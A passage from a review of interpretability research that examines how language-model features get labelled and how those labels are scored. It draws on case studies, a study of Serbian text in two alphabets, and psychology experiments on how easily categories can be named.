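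The coffee and coffin case looks like the same kind of error. Ronge and colleagues tested two features in Llama 3.1 with almost identical labels. The layer 18 feature fit its label. It was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese versions of a passage, and its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences ordered from unrelated to closely related to coffee. The layer 29 feature is the one that is also active on "coffin". A reader with only the labels could not tell which feature responded to the meaning of "coffee" and which to its spelling.

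Two other cases were similar. A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts was also active on other words containing "mor". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also active on mentions of a photographer's exposure settings. Turning it down suppressed the word "exposure" in text about photography too.

In all three cases the labeler described a meaning, but the feature seems to have responded to a word or a string of letters. As with "coffin", either the examples the labeler saw or a preference for topics over spellings could explain this. Ronge and colleagues picked these cases to show that labels can fail, so the cases don't show how often labels fail. All three patterns are also easy to describe in English.

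### Serbian in two alphabets

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured how well labels hold up on less familiar text. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Unlike translation, which changes a sentence's words, grammar and often its shade of meaning, this conversion changes only the characters. So if a feature is active on only one version, a difference in meaning cannot be the reason.

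The study used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel writing, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. A language model also reworded each sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Karne ran all the sentences through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features were active at the end of each one. The feature labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features.

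To be included, a feature had to be active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, which have little in common except their meaning. Its label also had to describe content, such as "Olympic athletes", rather than spelling or language. Karne then counted how often each feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence. These are the miss rates at the four layers for which labels were available:

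| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the two Serbian versions average 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English but only about twice the rate for Russian. These gaps are probably too large, because Karne selected features that were active on the English and Russian versions, which favors those languages. Karne therefore treats the figures as upper bounds.

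The comparison between alphabets avoids this problem, because neither Cyrillic nor Latin Serbian was used in the selection. The miss rates for the two are almost the same at layer 16, but by layer 53 the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate. Labels from a second language model gave a ratio of 1.36, and the gap also grew with depth in two smaller Gemma models.

The likely cause is training data. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Serbian speakers also seem to use the Latin alphabet more than the Cyrillic. But the same Serbian text also takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic, and that difference matters to a model. Karne showed that it has little to do with how much the sets of active features overlap, but did not run the same check on the miss rates. Looking only at the end of each sentence could also inflate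 the miss rates, since a feature that was active only earlier would count as a miss.

The study shows that labels imply too wide a range. Someone who reads "diseases and conditions" will expect the feature to be active on any text about disease, and has no way of knowing that it works less well in Serbian. This differs from a preference for existing words, because "diseases, but less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic" is an ordinary description that a labeler who saw no Serbian examples had no reason to write. The labels also have little influence on the measured gap between the alphabets, which comes from how the features behave. When Karne dropped the requirement about content and included every feature that was active on both the English and the Russian sentence, the ratios between the alphabets hardly changed.

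A smaller check in the same study may be more informative about naming. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand. The labels fitted the features' strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For instance, one feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label doesn't fit even the English version, so the difference in alphabet isn't needed to explain the mismatch. The feature evidently responds to something its label leaves out. The check does not show whether a better label was available, and Karne was the only annotator.

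### Features defined by what they do

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the usual examples of activating text do not show. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither topic is a good label on its own, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

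They tested two ways of giving the labeler this missing information. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores most and suppresses those with the lowest scores most. The second turns the feature up on a few random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model reads the list of tokens and writes a label.

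To test the labels, the researchers amplified a feature while the model wrote, then asked a judge which of three sets of texts matched the feature's label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly in 49% of cases when labels were based on the examples that activated the feature most strongly, and in 57% when they were based on the tokens the feature promoted and suppressed. The example-based labels were better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best.

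The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for another 23%, the label based on outputs was a broader version of the one based on inputs. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. So even an accurate label often describes only part of a feature's role.

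Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods, which read outputs as tokens, can describe only what the model's tokens can express and may struggle with features such as those that track position in a text. Some of the dense features that Sun and colleagues studied track position, rising or falling with the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.

Features that regulate the model's confidence are harder still to read from tokens. In 2024 Stolfo, Wu and others described individual neurons with this job, often called entropy neurons, and Sun and colleagues found SAE features that seem to do the same. Before the model scores the possible next tokens, it divides its final activation **x** by the activation's overall size. Leaving out some details,

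scores = *W***x** / size(**x**)

where *W* is the matrix that turns activations into scores. Some directions have almost no effect on *W***x**. Adding activity in such a direction leaves the top of the fraction nearly unchanged but makes **x** larger, so all the scores shrink together. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the scores shrink to 1 and 0, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less certain, and the entropy of its prediction rises from about 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

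Sun and colleagues found a pair of features in Gemma 2 2B whose activity closely followed the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, and the effect was much weaker when they held the size in the formula fixed, as this explanation predicts. The text that activates such features gives few clues to what they do, and the features mostly promote obscure tokens that the model rarely saw in training. The label "makes the model less certain" is short and simple, but labelers lacked the measurement they needed to arrive at it.

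Other dense features may need a label that describes a role instead of a topic. One pair in a middle layer seemed to stand for casino facts and looking for a buyer in one text, and for healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened these features and had a language model judge which of the two ideas the continuation followed. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. The features may work like placeholders that track whichever idea is currently active, in which case any fixed topic would be the wrong label. But Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each feature represents a single general property too abstract for people to interpret, which would make them unfamiliar features in the full sense.

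Researchers seem to have dismissed some dense features before finding out what they did. Anthropic's remark about noise is the clearest admission, although Anthropic didn't say which features or how many. The functions found so far, such as tracking position, promoting words that begin with a certain letter or adjusting confidence, are all easy to put into words. This suggests that the main obstacle was a lack of evidence about what the features did. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and the ones they could explain are bound to be easier to describe. The rest could be mixtures of sparser features, as Sun and colleagues suspect some are, or have functions that nobody has thought to test for.

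## How people choose names for patterns

A labeler can only test a description that someone has thought of. Psychologists have studied how people think of descriptions by using artificial categories, where the experimenter knows the right answer and can choose how easy it is to put into words.

### Rules with and without a ready word

Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, showed people circles with three coloured segments and asked them to sort each circle into category A or B. One colour in each circle determined its category. In one version, every circle with a blue segment belonged to A and every circle with an orange segment belonged to B, while the other two colours predicted the correct category only 75% of the time. Participants began by guessing and learned from feedback over 24 trials. Half of them saw colours with obvious English names, while the other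 half followed the same rule with in-between shades, such as a pinkish grey and a yellowish green.

To find out which colours are easy to name, the researchers used an online survey with nearly three million responses. They measured agreement with Simpson's diversity index:

D = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of responses to a colour and *n*ᵢ is the number of people who gave the *i*-th name, so D is the chance that two random responses are the same. If six people out of ten say "red" and four say "pink", D is 0.47. If the other four all give different names, D is 0.33. The easy colours in the first experiment had D values between 0.65 and 0.73, and the hard ones between 0.05 and 0.13.

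Participants with easy colours sorted 84% of the circles correctly, compared with 68% for those with hard colours. Six more experiments varied the materials. The effect size in the last column is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. For 2A and 2B, the divisor is instead the spread of participants' individual gaps, so those two effect sizes are not strictly comparable with the rest.

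| Experiment | Materials | Correct, easy to name | Correct, hard to name | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Colours | 84.0% | 67.7% | 1.01 |
| 1B | Same colours, different deciding pair | 82.7% | 75.0% | 0.62 |
| 2A | As 1B, each person saw both kinds | 76.3% | 61.9% | 0.95 |
| 2B | New colours, closely matched | 77.6% | 65.5% | 0.93 |
| 3A | Random polygons | 85.9% | 68.3% | 1.12 |
| 3B | Polygons matched for how easy they are to tell apart | 81.5% | 66.3% | 0.93 |
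| 4 | Figures upright or rotated | 72.2% | 64.4% | 0.46 |

Most of the changes were meant to rule out the possibility that colours that are easy to name are also easier to tell apart. In experiment 1B, the deciding colours were red and brown, which are closer together on a standard scale of colour difference than the two hard-to-name shades. For 2B, the researchers chose two sets of colours that other students could tell apart equally fast, in 528 milliseconds on average. The last experiment used tangrams, figures built from triangles, which look like a duck or a camel when upright and like nothing in particular when rotated. This was the tightest control, because rotating a figure does not change its corners or its complexity. The advantage for nameable figures remained, but it was about half as large as in most of the other experiments.

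People could learn the hard rules too. In the first two experiments, 16 of the 50 participants with hard colours were still below 75% correct in the final block of trials, compared with two of the 50 with easy colours. For most people, lacking a word only made the pattern slower to find. But annotators with thousands of features to label will not spend long on each one, so they could easily miss a pattern that is slow to find. These results are good evidence for the first form of vocabulary bias, in which people overlook a pattern because no word brings it to mind.

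### Are the words responsible?

In *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, Lupyan and Zettersten defend the view that using words helps to form categories. The alternative is that people already have the categories and learn which words go with them. If the alternative is right, red might be easy to name because it is easy to notice, and having a word for it would not explain the results of these experiments.

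Zettersten and Lupyan consider several rival explanations of this kind. Their shapes were novel, so participants are unlikely to have seen the nameable ones more often, and the rotated figures control for most kinds of complexity. They find meaning the hardest explanation to exclude. An upright camel is easier to name than a rotated one, but it is also easier to recognise *as a camel*, and they accept that easier recognition could explain the benefit. Changing the pictures will never fully separate naming from recognition, because people can usually name what they recognise.

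A cleaner test would keep the pictures the same and make words harder to use, for example by giving participants a second task that occupies their verbal abilities. When Zettersten and Lupyan tried a mild version of this, the advantage of nameable colours did not shrink. They suggest that the task may have been too easy, or that years of naming colours had already changed how people represent them, in which case interfering with language during the experiment would not remove the advantage.

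Ermakov and Kotov (2018), in *More nameable features improve learning of statistically sparse categories*, replicated the basic effect, with 86.4% correct for features that were easy to name and 81.7% for features that were hard to name. They found no significant effect when participants did a verbal task at the same time, but that estimate was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.88, which includes the 0.44 they measured without the verbal task, so the task may have removed the effect or left it unchanged.

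Researchers can also teach people new words. Fotiadis and Protopapas (2016), in *No Effect of Verbal Labels for the Shapes on Type II Categorization Tasks*, had 24 students spend two days learning made-up names for two abstract shapes. Another 24 learned to pair the shapes with Chinese characters they could not name, and a third group of 24 did not see the shapes beforehand. All the students then had to discover a rule that combined shape and colour. Fourteen students in each of the first two groups found it, and 16 in the third. The same researchers had earlier found that names helped people learn categories of sounds, but they could not repeat that result with shapes.

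This null result is some evidence against the view that words cause the effect, but it is not decisive. The students only had to tell two shapes apart and could do so almost perfectly after training, which left little room for a name to help. A word learned two days earlier may also have less effect than one used since childhood.

Evidence from children points the other way. In *Nameability supports rule-based category learning in children and adults*, Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues (2023) repeated the colour task with 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six. The effect size was 1.06 for adults and, in the final block, 0.57 for children. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with the difficult colours. In a review, *The Nameability Effect and its Importance for Category Learning*, Abaltusov, Afonin and colleagues (2023) add that this knowledge did not predict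 how well the children did with the easy colours, so general ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But vocabulary was not randomly assigned, and a child who pays close attention to shades might learn both the words and the categories more easily.

Radulescu, Vong and Gureckis (2022), in *Name that state*, propose a mechanism. In their first experiment, 98 people repeatedly chose among three creatures that differed in colour and shape. One "magic" colour or shape paid off 75% of the time, and creatures without it paid off 25% of the time. People found the magic feature more reliably when the colours and shapes had obvious names. The researchers reproduced this with a simulated learner whose learning rate for each feature was

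η = 1 / (1 + *e*^H)

where H is the uncertainty of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, about which name fits the feature. The more uncertain the name, the slower the learning. The simulation shows that such a mechanism would be enough to produce the human pattern. It is not independent evidence that people learn this way, because the researchers built the link between names and learning into the model.

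If labelers find nameable patterns first, a catalogue of network features will contain too many of them, whether the words themselves help or merely accompany something else that does. The cause may not matter much to someone reading the catalogue, but it matters more for the remedy. Coining words for unfamiliar features should help labelers notice them if the lack of words was the obstacle, but will help less if the features are hard to perceive anyway.

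### One clear feature or many weak ones

The effect of names also depends on the kind of rule. Ermakov and Kotov found no advantage for easy names when people had to learn a probabilistic rule, in which several features each count toward the answer but none decides it. Accuracy was 75.2% with easy names and 76.3% with hard ones. The review by Abaltusov and colleagues describes an experiment in which people could sort pictures by a single feature or by overall resemblance. They relied on a single feature more often when the features were easy to name.

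This may be relevant to neural networks, where a feature can depend on many weak cues at once. If one of those cues has a familiar name, a person might settle on it and stop looking. The label would then be the nearest available word, which is the second form of the bias. Applying the finding to feature names is a guess, because the participants sorted pictures and were not asked to name anything.

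In the colour survey behind Zettersten and Lupyan's experiments, people gave varied names to colours that had no good name. The most common name for a pinkish grey was "grey", but it made up only 7% of responses. Others included "light dusty rose" and "slightly neutral lavender". "Brown" was the most common name for both an ordinary brown and a reddish clay shade, but 82% of responses used it for the first and only 9% for the second.

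So most people gave the clay shade a more specific name that few others used, rather than forcing it into the nearest familiar category. A researcher who kept only the most popular answer would label both colours "brown", creating a descriptive collision that hardly any individual labeler caused. In McCann's set of 722 hand-labelled features, by contrast, labels repeat because the annotators themselves chose the same short phrases.

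### Useful attributes that nobody could name

Some computer-vision researchers have deliberately selected features that people can name. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, wanted a program to recognise images by properties such as "spotted" or "congested", so that it could also describe things it had never seen. Each property had to help separate the image classes, and people had to be able to name it.

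The program worked with numerical summaries of an image's colours or layout. It looked for classes it still confused with each other and found a boundary that split them into two groups. To show a person what the boundary separated, it arranged 45 images in order from one side to the other. If the person named the property that changed across the images, the program added it to its vocabulary. The person could also reject the boundary.

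To test the system, Parikh and Grauman generated every split it could propose for two sets of eight classes, one of outdoor scenes and one of animals. Using two kinds of image summary for each set produced nearly 1,000 splits. Twenty online workers saw each split, named the property and rated it from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). A split counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3. On average, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word for the 50 most obvious splits, and about six did for the 50 most subtle.

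One rejected split put elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. It helped the program tell the animals apart, but workers could not see a clear property in it. Parikh and Grauman also plotted the accuracy the program could reach if it kept every split, named or not. They called this an upper bound and attributed the named vocabulary's lower accuracy to the requirement that people be able to understand the attributes.

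The system also tried to predict which splits people would accept. It learned what the boundaries of named splits had in common and discarded candidates that looked too different, before any person saw them. The predictions were better than chance and saved the annotators work. But a new kind of property is likely to resemble past successes less than a familiar kind does. Parikh and Grauman recognised that the vocabulary might therefore keep growing in the directions it already covered. They argued that the system's search for splits that complement the existing ones would counteract this.

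This is the clearest case of the first form of the bias, since the program dropped useful features because people could not name them, and its designers measured usefulness without relying on words. It is less clear how much was lost, because the version that kept every split had more splits to work with, which must explain some of its advantage. The rating also measures nameability only indirectly, because workers rated how obvious a property looked, and a subtle property can still have a name. Only 4% of ratings were "very subtle".

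### Naming dimensions found in data

Another approach is to have an algorithm find the dimensions first and then ask people what they are. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) did this with human judgments in *Revealing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Natural Objects Underlying Human Similarity Judgements*. They showed people images of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting about 1.46 million answers for 1,854 objects.

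Their model gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, *s*. For objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the predicted chance that people choose *k* as the odd one out is

exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a spoon, the model predicts that people will pick out the spoon 79% of the time. Training adjusts the numbers to fit people's answers, and a penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero, much as in a sparse autoencoder.

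The result was 49 dimensions, most of them easy to recognise, such as animals, food, metal objects and colourful things. The researchers also tested whether people could use the dimensions without being told their names. Participants saw example images placed along a scale and accurately judged where a new object belonged. This is a useful precedent for unfamiliar features, because it tests whether people grasp a pattern separately from whether they have a word for it.

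*Core dimensions of human material perception* applies a similar method to materials. Over 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs yielded 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". The researchers describe the dimensions as intuitively interpretable.

The dimensions in these results come from human choices, and people may well have used words to make those choices ("two animals and a tool"). Hebart and colleagues also took their objects from a collection built around English nouns that people can picture and name. People judging objects they can name are likely to produce nameable dimensions, so we can't infer from these results that most of what a network learns will also have a name.

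*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares humans and networks directly, using the same general framework for both. Many of the network's dimensions looked interpretable and seemed to match human ones. But the human dimensions were mostly about meaning, whereas the network relied much more on visual properties. Closer comparison also showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than one would expect if each represented a particular property.

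Of the studies with human participants discussed here, this one comes closest to showing the nearest-word form of the bias. A dimension can seem to fit a familiar name but turn out not to follow that name's meaning. This may happen because there is no better word, but a dimension that mixes several properties would also look inconsistent. The network's reliance on visual properties doesn't show which explanation is right, since many textures and colours have good names.

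### Which neurons researchers write about

Researchers also choose which units to describe, and memorable ones attract attention. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's 4,096 units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, penalizing it for using many units. The classifier relied heavily on one unit, which became known as the "sentiment neuron".

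The name fit the unit's behavior in some respects. On a collection of film reviews, that unit alone separated positive from negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed its value while the network generated reviews, the reviews came out positive or negative depending on the value.

*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) examined whether the rest of the network also carried information about sentiment. Removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier's ability to detect sentiment and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. The label was therefore reasonable, but the word "the" in "the sentiment neuron" was misleading, because other neurons also held plenty of information about sentiment.

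Radford and colleagues found the neuron by searching the network using reviews already marked as positive or negative, which has the same limit as choosing labels from a fixed list. But they were not trying to catalogue the network, and one famous neuron is weak evidence of how often researchers pass over others.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) asked whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, they scored each unit in several image-recognition networks by its class selectivity:

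selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only on cats scores 1. The researchers then switched units off and measured how much worse the network performed. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted the drop in performance. DeepMind wrote in a summary of the work that interpretable "cat neurons" were no more important than "confusing" neurons with no obvious preference.

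Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) later confirmed, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's effect on overall accuracy. But they also found that removing one unit could seriously harm recognition of a few classes, and that selectivity helped predict this harm. For example, removing a cat neuron may greatly reduce accuracy on cats but barely change the average over hundreds of classes.

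Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, they report that selectivity could be cut by more than half in one network without reducing accuracy, while increasing it reduced accuracy in every network they tried. These networks evidently don't depend on highly selective units to work well.

Together, these experiments weaken one reason for concentrating on the units that are easiest to describe, which is that those units contribute most to the network's performance. They provide much less evidence about units that have no name, because selectivity for a class is a poor measure of whether people can name a unit. A unit that responds to fur on cats, dogs and bears would have low selectivity for any one of them, but anyone who looked at its examples could call it "fur".

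## How language models choose names and how the names are scored

Language models write most feature labels, and they learned to write from human text. They may have picked up people's preference for patterns that already have a name, and researchers' instructions could strengthen that preference.

### What researchers ask the labeler for

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2, based on the five excerpts, out of about 60,000, that activated the neuron most strongly. OpenAI acknowledged that this format might not suit neurons that represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for", but did not claim to have found such a neuron. It reported that most of the well-labelled neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones. This would be expected if labelers do best with familiar patterns,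 although "interesting" was the researchers' own loose judgement. The paper's list of contributions also credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were "overly broad".

Paulo and colleagues published the full instructions for their labeler. It must describe what the marked words have in common, keep the description short, and not list several possible interpretations. It need not mention uninformative examples. These instructions are sensible for producing a readable catalogue, but they all favour familiar phrases. An unfamiliar feature usually takes more words to describe. A labeler that need not mention uninformative examples can set aside passages that don't fit the first pattern it finds, even though they may be evidence against that pattern. And because it can give only one interpretation, any more unusual alternative goes untested.

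In one of the worked examples in the instructions, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer calls them common idioms in text with a positive tone. Many of the study's labels also combine a linguistic category with a vague theme, such as one that begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects". The worked examples may have encouraged this style, but the labeler might have written that way without them.

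Paulo and colleagues found that having the labeler reason step by step before answering made little difference. The median detection score was 0.73 with this reasoning and 0.74 without it. The labelers in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system improved after testing their labels on new passages, so new evidence may help more than longer reasoning about the same evidence.

Two of Paulo and colleagues' features show how much a label can depend on the examples the labeler sees. Given only the strongest examples of one feature, the labeler described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples of all strengths, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", which are linked by spelling rather than meaning, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food, the wider range of examples lowered the score. The strongest examples produced a clear label that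 scored 0.89, while the mixed ones produced a label about words that appear near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, little better than guessing. The labeler seems to have resorted to describing grammar when it could not find a pattern.

### A preference for common phrases as a formula

A language model gives common phrases higher probabilities than rare ones, so they start with an advantage as names. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this advantage in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. For each of about 20,000 units in image networks, they asked three people to describe what activated it. Many of the descriptions were accurate but generic, such as "text" for a unit that responded specifically to text on screens.

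The researchers therefore built a labeler that looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

*E* is the set of image regions that activate the unit most. The first term is based on the probability that a person would use *d* for those regions, and the second on the probability that they would use it for any unit at all. Suppose people would describe a unit's images as "animals" 10% of the time and as "grass around animals" 6% of the time. They use "animals" for 5% of all units, but "grass around animals" for only 0.01%. If λ is zero, "animals" scores higher. At λ = 0.2, the value the researchers chose, the more specific description scores higher, with −0.97 compared to −1.70 for "animals".

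This correction is only partial. By Bayes' rule, log p(d | E) equals log p(E | d) + log p(d), minus a term that is the same for every description. The labeler is therefore maximising

log p(E | d) + (1 − λ) log p(d)

and with λ at 0.2, it keeps 80% of its original preference for common descriptions. Removing all of it would require λ = 1. Hernandez and colleagues found that this tends to produce broken English, because it also penalises words like "the".

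The correction brought the labeler's descriptions closer to people's on four networks not used in training. Scores for similarity in meaning rose by between 0.01 (from 0.30 to 0.31) and 0.08 (from 0.27 to 0.35). But when an image concept was missing from the training descriptions, the labeler sometimes chose a familiar but wrong name, or a vague one. It called brass instruments noodle dishes and described another unit's images as having "similar color patterns". These are nearest-word errors, although the words were missing from the labeler's training data rather than from English.

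Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, added a preference for expected words instead of subtracting one. They do not ask a model to propose a label. They start with a blend of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, where token *i* has weight *p*ᵢ, and insert this blend into a prompt as if it were a word. The model then judges whether each word in a text is an example of it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce an error, adjusts the weights to lower

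L = L_acc + λ_ent L_ent + λ_kl L_kl

L_acc is the error in predicting when the feature is active. L_ent is the entropy of the weights, and including it pushes the blend towards a single token. The last term, which Schulz and Fallows describe as encouraging linguistic naturalness, is

L_kl = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model itself would put token *i* in that position. Once all the weight is on one token, this reduces to −log *q*ᵢ. A token with a probability of 1 in 100 then adds 4.6 to L_kl, and a token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8. The rarer token can win only if it improves the predictions enough to make up the difference of 9.2, multiplied by λ_kl.

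Schulz and Fallows tested this on artificial features, each either on or off for every token. The method returned "animal" and "number" for two of them. For a feature active on Chinese text, it returned "中文", which means "Chinese", although the rest of the prompt was in English. For mammals it returned the fragment "mamm", even though "mammals" was available as a token. An English speaker would not have written either of these last two labels, so the naturalness term did not force a conventional label. However, Schulz and Fallows tuned the settings for each feature, and different weights might have forced one.

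An earlier attempt at the mammal feature produced "animal" because the training text contained few animals other than mammals, although it looks like a preference for the more common word. With more of those other animals in the text, the method produced "mamm". The method also failed on a feature for palindromes, words that read the same backwards, and produced "a". The model could not recognise palindromes reliably even when the researchers gave it the correct label. Any method that uses a model to test labels has this limit, because a label can succeed only if the model knows how to apply it. A newly coined word would fail for the same reason unless it came with a definition or examples.

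### Four ways to score a label

Most scores measure how well a language model, called the judge, can use a label to predict what a feature does. For example, the judge might be given the label "apologies" for the invented feature that is active on apologies asking for forgiveness.

In simulation, the method OpenAI used in 2023, the judge predicts the feature's activation on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For "Please forgive me for shouting", suppose the actual activations are 2, 8, 4, 0 and 0, and the judge predicts 5, 10, 5, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.96, even though most of the non-zero predictions are far from the actual values, because correlation depends on the pattern of highs and lows and not on the overall scale.

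In detection, the judge gives only a yes or no for each passage. If it accepts 90 of 100 passages that activate the feature and rejects all of 100 random passages that do not, its accuracy is 95%. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones. The correct answer is yes if the marked word is "forgive" and no if it is "shouting". If the judge is right about 17 of 20 passages, the score is 0.85. Both methods are also cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a Llama judge costs about $590 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation.

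The intervention score compares how likely the judge finds the label after reading text written with the feature turned up and after reading ordinary text:

S = average log p(label | altered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

If the judge gives "apologies" a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.1% after the ordinary text, S is log 20, or about 3.0. Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and such an effect is easy to name. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, which fits the evidence that some features are easier to describe by their effects.

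The scores can differ sharply. One label in the same study describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could tell which verbs belonged, but 0.43 on detection, because sentences with such verbs are very common. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation between detection and simulation scores was 0.44. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

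### Why broad labels score well

The 95% accuracy in the apology example depends on the random passages. Suppose apologies meant to close a subject, which do not activate the feature, occur in one passage in 2,000. About 95% of random samples of 100 passages will then contain none, so the judge is rarely tested on them. If 100 of these apologies replace the random passages, the judge accepts 90 of them too, because "apologies" fits them as well as it fits the activating passages. Accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

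Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of their features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, and random passages rarely contain the same words in a different context. Random passages therefore cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in some contexts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* sets a stricter standard, which requires a neuron to be active on *all and only* the strings that refer to the labelled concept.

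Weak counterexamples help broad labels. Familiar words are often broader than less familiar ones, as "animal" is broader than "mammal", so a score that does not penalise breadth will tend to favour them. This fault is not itself a vocabulary bias, because it also helps broad labels that are obscure.

Fuzzing tests can have a more basic flaw. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines tests stored on Neuronpedia for features of GPT-2 small (2019). In one test, the 20 activating examples are 17-token windows centred on the strongest activation, so the correct token is always the ninth. The test also has five non-activating examples, in which a program placed the marks. Ignoring the label and answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked gets almost every item right, and outscores the language models that served as judges. Because 20 of the 25 examples are positive, even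 answering yes every time would score 80%. The judges' lower scores suggest that they did not fully exploit the shortcut, but a high score on such a test is poor evidence that the label is good.

Scores also depend a good deal on chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. This share is near 1 when features keep their scores and near 0 when the scores are mostly noise. For detection, it was 0.82 and 0.93 in the two language models studied when only the wording of the label changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when a new random set of activating examples was drawn. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another, even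 though the average score was fairly stable.

Researchers who keep only features with high scores are therefore choosing partly at random. This would make a bias against unfamiliar features harder to see in a single run, since many familiar features would drop out too.

For fuzzing, the share was only 0.24 and 0.27 when the wording changed, although the paraphrases were meant to keep the same meaning. Researchers could therefore test the judge by writing each label once in common words and once in unusual ones, then checking whether the common version tends to score higher.

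Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages, on a scale from unrelated to a full description of the active tokens. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a user study in which an automated score for image features reflected how good people thought the labels were. Other common measures of SAE quality did not correlate with that score. These results show that the scores track what people consider a good label, but they do not rule out vocabulary bias. If people also prefer broad, familiar labels, the scores could share that bias.

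### Testing a label against similar features

A detection score also doesn't show whether a label fits many other features equally well. McCann points out that two features with the same label must get the same score if they are active on the same test passages, and argues that a labeler under pressure to raise its detection score will increasingly choose generic labels that are true of a whole group of features.

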